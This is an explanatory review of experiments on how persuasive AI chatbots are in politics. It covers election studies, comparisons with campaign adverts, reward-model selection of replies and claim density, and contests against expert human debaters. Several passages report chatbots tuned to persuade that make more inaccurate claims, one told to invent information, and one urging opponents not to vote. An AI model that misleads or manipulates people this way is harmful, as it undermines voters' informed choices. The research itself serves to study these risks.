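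In all three elections, the chatbots changed candidate preference mostly among people who favoured the other side. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Supporters of a chatbot's own candidate had little room to move because many had already given the most favourable rating possible. Part of the likely Trump voters' shift may be the same statistical drift towards the middle that could have affected the Dallas results, because the 3.9-point figure compares them with their own earlier ratings instead of a control group.

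In the US, talking to a chatbot on the same side raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, mostly among people who had not already said they were certain to vote. Attempts to talk opponents out of voting had no significant effect. In Canada, encouragement to vote had no clear effect on turnout intentions overall, and in Poland it seemed to work only for Trzaskowski's supporters.

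Stated vote choices changed too. In the US, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 percentage points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by about 2. In Canada, the shares choosing Carney and Poilievre each differed by 8 to 10 points depending on which chatbot people had talked to. In Poland, the differences were about 9 points for Trzaskowski and 6 for Nawrocki in the first round, and 11 and 13 points when people were asked about a runoff between the two. Shifts of that size would decide most close elections if they happened across a whole electorate and lasted until polling day.

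### Why views of Trump and Harris moved less

Nature published the study's referee reports and the researchers' replies under an earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee asked why the effects were so much smaller in the US presidential election than in Canada or Poland, and Lin and colleagues offered three possible reasons.

One possible explanation for the smaller effect in the US is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so the chatbot had less to tell them. The Massachusetts results support this. Americans there changed their views on psychedelics a lot during the same campaign season, so the difference can't be that Americans are unusually stubborn. The stability of Americans' ratings also fits this explanation. In the US, people's first ratings and the chatbot they talked to together accounted for 94%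 of the variation in their second ratings, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. But more Americans started near one end of the scale, which would raise that figure by itself.

Another possible reason is that the US has two main parties, while Canadian and Polish voters have more options and may be less attached to any one of them. Some Polish participants preferred a candidate other than the two the chatbots promoted, and shifting their views is presumably easier than shifting a Trump supporter towards Harris. The number of candidates doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the Polish effects grew when only two remained.

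The US chatbot may also have weakened its own case. In one conversation, it praised Trump's judicial appointments to someone concerned about the Supreme Court and said in the same message that their vote might not affect the outcome. Lin and colleagues could not test how much this mattered, because every opponent in the US experiment received both arguments.

Half of the conversations in the US experiment were about character rather than policy. These were less persuasive, with a gap of about 2 points between the two chatbots, compared with almost 4 when the topic was policy. The fairest comparison with the Canadian and Polish results is therefore 4 points against 10, which is still a large difference.

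### A month later

More than a month after the US conversations, Lin and colleagues questioned the participants again, and 84% responded. People who had shifted towards a candidate during the conversation still showed about a third of that shift. If everyone who did not respond had fully returned to their original view, the figure would be about a quarter.

The researchers made these estimates indirectly, by measuring how much each person's rating changed straight after the conversation and calculating how much of that change remained later. In their simulations, this method detected a lasting effect in 85% of cases, while comparing the two randomly assigned groups a second time did so in 41%. But the indirect method also counts changes unrelated to the chatbot's arguments, which only the group comparison can exclude.

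In that comparison, about 26% of the original difference in candidate preference remained. This was less than 1 point out of 100 and could not be distinguished from zero. Results for vote choice were mixed. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the share choosing Trump was the same in both groups. Some of the effect probably lasted a month, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the immediate shift. Other experiments have followed people for five to ten months.

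The conspiracy theorists' doubts lasted better, perhaps because few of them later heard a professional campaign for their old belief, whereas American voters in October 2024 could hardly avoid one.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Bailey and Torres describe the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters as roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Lin and colleagues were more cautious, writing in their replies to the referees that their effects were not that much larger than those of traditional adverts, particularly in the US. Both comparisons are between effects measured on different people in different years.

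Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots and a type of advert that campaigns use in the same experiment. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues. On immigration, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 30- to 60-second video of an advocate, or chatted with an AI system. The advert and the chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against a rise to $15 an hour. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advert with a blank page, so the researchers took the advert's effect from their own earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

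| | College fees: percentage-point shift in favour | Minimum wage: percentage-point shift against a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign advert | 13.5 | 5.9 (from the earlier study) |

These are changes in the share of people taking a side, so they can't be compared with the average shifts that Lin and colleagues measured. Most have a margin of error of plus or minus 2 to 3 points. Every chatbot therefore beat the advert on college fees, but the differences between chatbots with adjacent scores may be due to chance. In the earlier study of an older Claude model, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

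The chatbots had more time than the advert. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. A campaign might close some of the gap if it could get voters to watch several adverts, or one long one. But the comparison is fair per voter reached, because campaigns buy adverts as long as the one tested and could offer conversations as long as these.

A second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, tested newer models and had them argue against each participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted positions by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that Claude models are generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the order depends partly on the instructions. When the researchers asked the models to persuade without advising them how, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points, ahead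 of Claude's 17.4. When they asked for arguments based on information, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 fell to 11.0.

The researchers attribute the chatbots' lead over adverts to recent gains in general ability. General ability may help but not be enough on its own, because Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in their second experiment despite being among the strongest of its time on a hard test of expert knowledge.

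All four models in the second experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side of an issue. Claude, for example, moved people by about 26 points in that direction and about 12 in the other. The people who heard the liberal arguments had opposed the policies, and they may have held their views less firmly than supporters did, so the result doesn't show that the models argue better for liberal policies.

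Across both experiments, the researchers noted only one case in which a model declined to take part, when Claude discussed both sides of the argument instead.

### Do participants say what researchers want to hear?

Participants who guess a study's purpose may change their answers to please the researchers, much as the British Conservatives softened their stated views on immigration before a discussion began.

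Accounts differ on whether participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did. But in the procedure that Lin and colleagues published, participants were told that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". They were told about the persuasion only at the end, although many must have noticed it sooner.

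Several results are hard to explain as politeness. In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued just as openly for a candidate but was told to avoid facts and evidence. The difference between the two sides' chatbots then fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. People who wanted to please the researchers would have had the same reason to do so with either version. In Massachusetts, the chatbots changed views on psychedelics and, to a smaller degree, on legalising drugs in general, but had no significant effect on views about cannabis. When the US chatbot suggested that opponents stay at home on election day, they didn't report being less likely to vote, though they might have been embarrassed to admit it.

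Politeness could still account for some of the movement. People may find it more awkward to ignore a well-supported argument than a vague one, and so shift their rating a few points without being convinced. They may also repeat a rating they have just given to look consistent, which would make the measured shift smaller. An actual vote would be better evidence than a rating, but Lin and colleagues chose not to collect data on how participants voted, and told them about the persuasion before election day to avoid influencing the result.

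### What paid volunteers can show

These experiments give good evidence about what happens when someone reads and answers a chatbot's arguments, but little about how many people would choose to. In Lin and colleagues' study, 94% of the Americans who reached the conversation stage finished, and the dropout rate was about the same for both chatbots. But these participants had signed up to answer surveys for money and were willing to chat with an AI system when asked.

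The participants may also be easier to persuade than other voters. Those who trusted AI more tended to move further, and those more involved in politics tended to move less. There were still effects among people who distrusted AI or were involved in politics, so a broader sample would probably show smaller shifts rather than none. Lin and colleagues expect that getting opponents to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, and opponents were the group whose preferences moved most.

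A campaign would also have trouble presenting its chatbot as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when participants believed it was politically biased, even though it argued for the consensus among academic economists. Voters may be similarly wary of a chatbot with a party's name on it.

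## What makes a chatbot persuasive, and does it need the truth?

Some chatbots persuade better than others, and a few sentences of new instructions can make the same chatbot better or worse at it. The largest study of the reasons, by Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant answered three questions about a political issue on a scale of 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. They then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position, and answered the questions again. The 707 positions covered subjects such as immigration, housing and defence, and were balanced between left and right. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average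 conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. Around 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers also varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, to measure how much each affected persuasion. On average, a conversation shifted participants' views by 9.4 points.

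| What changed | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| A second model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A second model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

### Larger models and better training

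In the first row, a model's scale is the number of arithmetic operations its developer used to train it to predict text. By that measure, the largest model in the study was tens of thousands of times the size of the smallest. The gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in scale has a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.1.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, allowed a fairer test. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of them the same further training in ordinary conversation, so that they differed mainly in scale. Each tenfold increase in scale reliably added 1.8 points. If the overall trend continued, a developer would need a thousand times as much computing to add 5 points.

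Larger commercial models were not clearly more persuasive. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably several times larger, and 9.1 for Grok-3, which is probably larger still. The March version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. That gap is slightly more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing. OpenAI must have changed something in post-training, but outsiders could not see what. The model sizes are outside estimates, so the comparison is rough.

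Hackenburg and colleagues tested two of their own methods for post-training models to be persuasive. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the study. This added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

The other method used a reward model, which scores another model's output. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, along with how each participant's opinion had changed, to predict how persuasive an unfinished conversation would turn out to be. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. If someone objected that a policy would cost too much, the drafts might include a comparison with another country, a concession and a story about a family. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

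This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it. With it, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

That may be true, but the small model relied on a reward model to select its responses. The researchers had made that reward model by training GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, using data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A government or a rich campaign could assemble something similar, but a lone propagandist would find it harder, at least until someone released a reward model that others could copy.

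Commercial models gained less from the method, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference. The experiment may also understate how well the method could work, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. The reward model therefore could not switch from statistics to a story when statistics were failing.

### Facts, stories and values

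Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions for the chatbot. One told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, and another to tell stories. Others told it to appeal to the listener's moral values, to point out that similar people agreed, to use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, as in deep canvassing. The seventh described all of these approaches and let the chatbot choose, and the eighth recommended none of them.

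Conversations moved opinions by 8.3 points when the chatbot was given no advice on how to persuade. Instructions to use facts raised this to 10.6 points, while the next best instructions added only 1.4 points to the 8.3. Instructions to use moral appeals or deep canvassing moved opinions less than giving no advice.

The failure of deep canvassing is surprising, because Kalla and Broockman's canvassers needed personal stories as well as arguments. But a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, and people may not value its sympathy much. The canvassers were also trying to reduce prejudice against a group, while most of the chatbots argued about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to how AI currently carries out these techniques.

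Newer models respond less predictably to the instructions about facts. Chen, Kalla and Le gave the models they tested exactly the same instructions the earlier study had used and found no overall gain. The instructions made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive, reducing GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. Grok and Claude did slightly better with them. The March 2025 GPT-4o, an OpenAI predecessor of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, had been among the models that benefited most in the earlier study.

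The instructions may help newer models less because these models use so many facts anyway. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that reused a persuasion prompt and some of the issues from Hackenburg and colleagues' study with a newer model. That model made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the average in the earlier study. This would explain why the instructions stopped helping, but not why GPT-5 became so much less persuasive when it followed them.

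### Does it help to know the person?

Many people's fears about AI and elections have centred on microtargeting, the practice of choosing or writing a political message to suit what the sender knows about the recipient. It became notorious after 2016, when newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it in the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election.

Microtargeting works only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose a campaign has two adverts and equal numbers of young and old voters. If one advert moves the young by 6 points and the old by 2, and the other does the reverse, then matching adverts to voters moves them by 6 points on average, instead of the 4 points from showing everyone the same advert. If the same advert works best for both groups, matching by age adds nothing.

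Before researchers used language models to target political messages, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested which political adverts worked best for whom, then targeted new participants accordingly. MIT News reports that matching adverts to a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the advert with the best average result. But the benefit varied a lot between issues. Velez and colleagues point out that even randomly chosen adverts changed opinions on a basic income in that study, while only targeted ones clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy. A 70% gain can also be small in absolute terms. If the best general advert moves people by 2 points, the targeted one moves them by 3.4.

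A language model can write a new message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each of several thousand participants and had it write them messages about one of four issues. The messages were persuasive, but on average no more so than messages written without the personal information. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Hackenburg said that either targeting by text is not very effective or GPT-4 was not good at it.

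Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring in two experiments in May 2024, each with about 1,850 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about teachers expressing political views in class. GPT-4 challenged each participant's position in one of four ways. Some participants read a general message, and some read a message tailored to their traits and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, which either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions to help them find their own reasons to change position. Most of the four approaches shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points.

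Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences of about 1.5 points or more. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to detect much smaller ones. Hackenburg's team tried telling the model a participant's initial rating and reasons, training it on personalised conversations, and giving the reward model further details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. Together, these methods added 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5 (interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no single method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues would have missed an effect that small, so the two studies are compatible.

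The best-known evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed. This is equivalent to the widely quoted 81% increase in the odds of agreement, since 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81. But both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters. Measuring the effect of the personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

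*Tailored to you* (2026) also summarises work by Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), who matched AI-written messages to people's personalities or political ideology, with encouraging results. Several of their tests, though, relied on how persuasive the messages seemed. Simulated audiences can be misleading too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which tests on simulated users suggested that a personalised chatbot would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. But real people who used the personalised chatbot behaved no differently from those who used an ordinary one.

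Profiles may add so little partly because a chatbot already adapts to the person during the conversation. If a participant says that rent controls drove her landlord to sell, the chatbot can answer that point without knowing her age or party. The chatbots that weakened belief in conspiracy theories also responded to each person's own reasons. Velez, Liu and Clifford (2026), in *Beyond belief change*, study this kind of tailoring, aimed at the particular beliefs that matter to someone's attitude. It could plausibly achieve more than demographic targeting. An assistant that remembers months of conversation also has far more information about its user than the nine or so facts in these experiments, and may be able to use it better.

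### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think that much of a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation. "Nurses' pay has fallen by a tenth since 2010" counts as a claim whether or not it is correct, but "Britain should be fairer to nurses" does not. The researchers had GPT-4o count the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

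Chatbots tended to be most persuasive under the instructions that led them to make the most claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims per conversation accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their experimental conditions, and 75% when only commercial models are included.

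They also picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, given the chatbot's model, training, instructions and information about the participant. These moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims, compared with overall averages of 9.4 points and 5.6 claims. At 0.3 points each, the 17 additional claims would account for about 5 points of the 6.5-point difference.

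The reward model made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about a third of a point. Most of its benefit therefore seems to have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen arguments or a more agreeable tone.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found an even closer relationship when they compared human and AI persuaders. Across 13 groups, including amateurs, champion debaters and several AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. It predicted differences among the human groups about as well as among the AI ones. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so message length alone probably doesn't explain the result. Slowing an AI to human speed and limiting the length of its messages reduced both the number of claims it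 made and how much it persuaded people.

These findings don't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, but each set changes many things at once. A chatbot told to present evidence may also sound more confident, stay on the subject and ask fewer questions, and any of these, rather than the claims, could be changing people's minds. The 2025 study's estimated correlation of 0.77 between claims and persuasion is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight sets of instructions.

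A more direct test is to take the facts away. When Lin and colleagues told their chatbots in Canada and Poland not to use facts, the chatbots lost most of their effect. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general. *Just the Facts* (2026), another experiment on conspiracy theories, shows how hard it is to remove only the facts. Its standard chatbot wrote 1,226 words and made 26 claims per conversation. The version without facts made only 7 claims, but it also wrote a third fewer words, and its instructions ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations. Another version, told to be brief, wrote half as many words as the standard one but still made about 18 claims. Comparing versions like these can show that content matters, but a cleaner test would change the number of claims and keep length, tone and reasoning the same.

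Chen, Kalla and Le had a language model rate 4,790 of their study conversations for ten persuasion techniques. The use of named sources and numbers had no relationship with how much people's views changed. The technique most strongly associated with persuasion was urging people to act, for example by calling a representative. This may well be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has started to agree. The ratings also measured how prominent evidence was in a conversation, not the number of claims. Still, they give reason to doubt that adding statistics always makes an argument more persuasive.

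Argyle and colleagues' results fit the idea that content matters more than presentation. They had GPT-4o summarise the main argument in each conversation or message. The chatbot made largely the same arguments whether it wrote a general message, tailored it or argued in conversation, and these approaches were about equally persuasive. The motivational interview, in which the chatbot offered no new information or arguments, was generally the weakest and had no clear effect on views about immigration.

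This may also explain why conversation was more persuasive than a written message in Hackenburg and colleagues' study but not in Argyle and colleagues'. If conversation persuades mainly by letting the chatbot give more information, it should lose its advantage when the chatbot makes much the same argument as the message. But Argyle and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries, which could hide differences in the number of supporting facts, and their conversations were short.

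If claims do persuade people, they might do so in several ways, which Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) could not tell apart. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people might take the number of points as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, in which case a dozen weak facts could work nearly as well as a dozen good ones. The effect may also be limited to opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), instructions to provide information increased people's support for a petition more than other approaches did, but not their willingness to sign it.

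### More persuasive, less accurate

If a chatbot persuades by making many claims, it matters whether they are true. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a sample of claims, its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. This standard is lenient, because a claim can be partly wrong and still pass.

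Several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Comparison | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models with a reward model, compared with none | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations, compared with no such training | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
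| A large Llama model told to invent information, compared with one told to use facts | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Instructing the models to use facts also made their claims less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the usual share. Those conversations also contained four times as many claims, so a participant would have read roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

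A chatbot can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Larger open models were more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones, and training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness. But GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a much older and smaller model. How developers train a model seems to affect its accuracy at least as much as the effort to persuade does.

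Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of persuasion than a cause of it. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. A chatbot told to keep producing evidence may run out of facts it has learned well and start to offer doubtful claims. A reward model that scores replies only for their effect on opinion does not penalise this.

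The direct test of lying, in the last row of the table, supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. Telling the Llama model to invent information lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points compared with telling it to use facts. With such a small difference, the experiment was very unlikely to find a large effect on persuasion, and it does not show how persuasive a chatbot could be with well-made lies.

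A chatbot can therefore persuade people without falsehoods, but using them doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the people talking to them mostly could not tell how accurate they were.

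## Is AI more persuasive than skilled people, and does it change behaviour?

Being more persuasive than an advert is a modest achievement for a chatbot, because an advert can't answer objections. A person typing in the same chat window is harder to beat, especially one with training and a chance to win a cash prize. In early contests, AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. In the largest contest, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, AI was more persuasive than every group of people it faced.

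### Early contests

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes 600 ten-minute debates involving 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

Without personal information about its opponents, GPT-4 persuaded them about as well as people did. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 22% higher against GPT-4 than against a person, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it had details such as the participant's age and political affiliation.

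The researchers originally reported that these personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than it was without them, but that result came from a calculation error, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is still large, at 49% higher odds, but its interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The debate results are therefore compatible with the tiny benefits from personal information that larger studies found.

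Participants in these debates earned nothing extra for winning. Arguing a case also seems to have affected them more than hearing the opposing one. They tended to finish closer to the side they had been told to defend, except when they debated a version of GPT-4 that had their personal details.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. On each of ten questions, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to argue for the right or wrong answer.

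Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 3 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10 when arguing for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy was 62% when a person tried to mislead quiz takers and 55% when Claude did.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice much less often afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people can learn to distrust a chatbot that repeatedly misleads them,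 which an experiment with one conversation per person would miss.

In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Overall, it was not significantly more persuasive than the people in the original experiment, but it was better at misleading quiz takers.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with people, including both of these. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference was effectively zero, at 0.02 SD in AI's favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the results varied much more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how AI and people would compare in any particular case. The average is also dated, since seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

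### Champions and canvassers

The human persuaders in most of these studies were ordinary people with little or no preparation. For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The earlier comparison of how many claims human and AI persuaders made comes from these experiments.

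In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policies on a scale of 0 to 100. Each policy statement included a drawback, such as keeping the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money. Software then connected each participant to a person or an AI model without revealing which. They exchanged text messages for up to ten turns, typically over 14 minutes, though participants could leave after two turns. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the researchers instructed them all to use information to argue their case.

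| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour; none | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; four days' notice and about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
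| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. To find the tournament winners, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,154 Prolific workers compete over three weeks and four rounds, then invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policies by voting for those they thought they could argue best. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

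Laypeople could win a £10 bonus. In each of the other groups, the best performer won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, usually £8 or £9, based on how well they did compared with the AI.

The tournament winners moved people about 50% further than the other laypeople did. The debaters, who had nearly nine years' experience on average, moved people only about a point further than the winners did. AI moved people by about 13 points on average. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points smaller than that.

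AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the policy, and slightly larger among those who knew less about it.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they had 43 of the debaters use a coaching tool in two four-hour sessions. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

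The debaters learned to argue more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The other approach was to slow the AI down and shorten its replies. In the original contest, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered with 294 words almost immediately. The researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and limited its replies to an average of about 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

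The AI therefore seems to have beaten the debaters by giving people more to read in the same number of turns, rather than by arguing better in the same amount of text. Participants' ratings support this. The slowed AI scored nearly 12 points lower than the normal one for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only about half as much, and people found it more human than the normal AI.

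The researchers changed speed and length together, so the test can't separate the two effects. The number of claims doesn't fully explain the result either. These changes cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, but the coached debaters made only four or five and were just as persuasive. Each additional claim may persuade less than the one before, or the debaters may have chosen better claims.

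Even at human speed, the AI matched some of the world's best debaters and was about twice as persuasive as the average layperson. A campaign could use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once with that level of skill, without training or paying a person for each one.

### What typing takes away from people

The format of these contests favoured the AI. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers, and they could not start typing until the participant had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues set these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers would probably reply faster than these persuaders could.

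Canvassers and debaters also normally speak. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, and a voice assistant can't usefully talk much faster than people can listen, so the AI would lose much of its speed advantage in a spoken conversation. Human persuaders might also gain from being seen and heard, although the researchers cite earlier studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive listening on video calls didn't make people more persuasive.

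All the persuaders were strangers to the participants. In ordinary life, people discuss politics with friends, relatives and colleagues, whose opinions may matter to them for reasons other than how many facts they offer. AI's lead over well-paid strangers may therefore not extend to people the participants have trusted for years.

The participants were also being paid to have the conversation. A 294-word reply might persuade someone who has agreed to read it, but put off someone who hasn't. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out after being matched with a person than with the AI, but the difference was too small to explain the AI's lead.

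### Raising money for charity

People can move an opinion slider just to be polite, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a control chatbot or one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. They chose a cause the canvassers knew well, as AppcoUK had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

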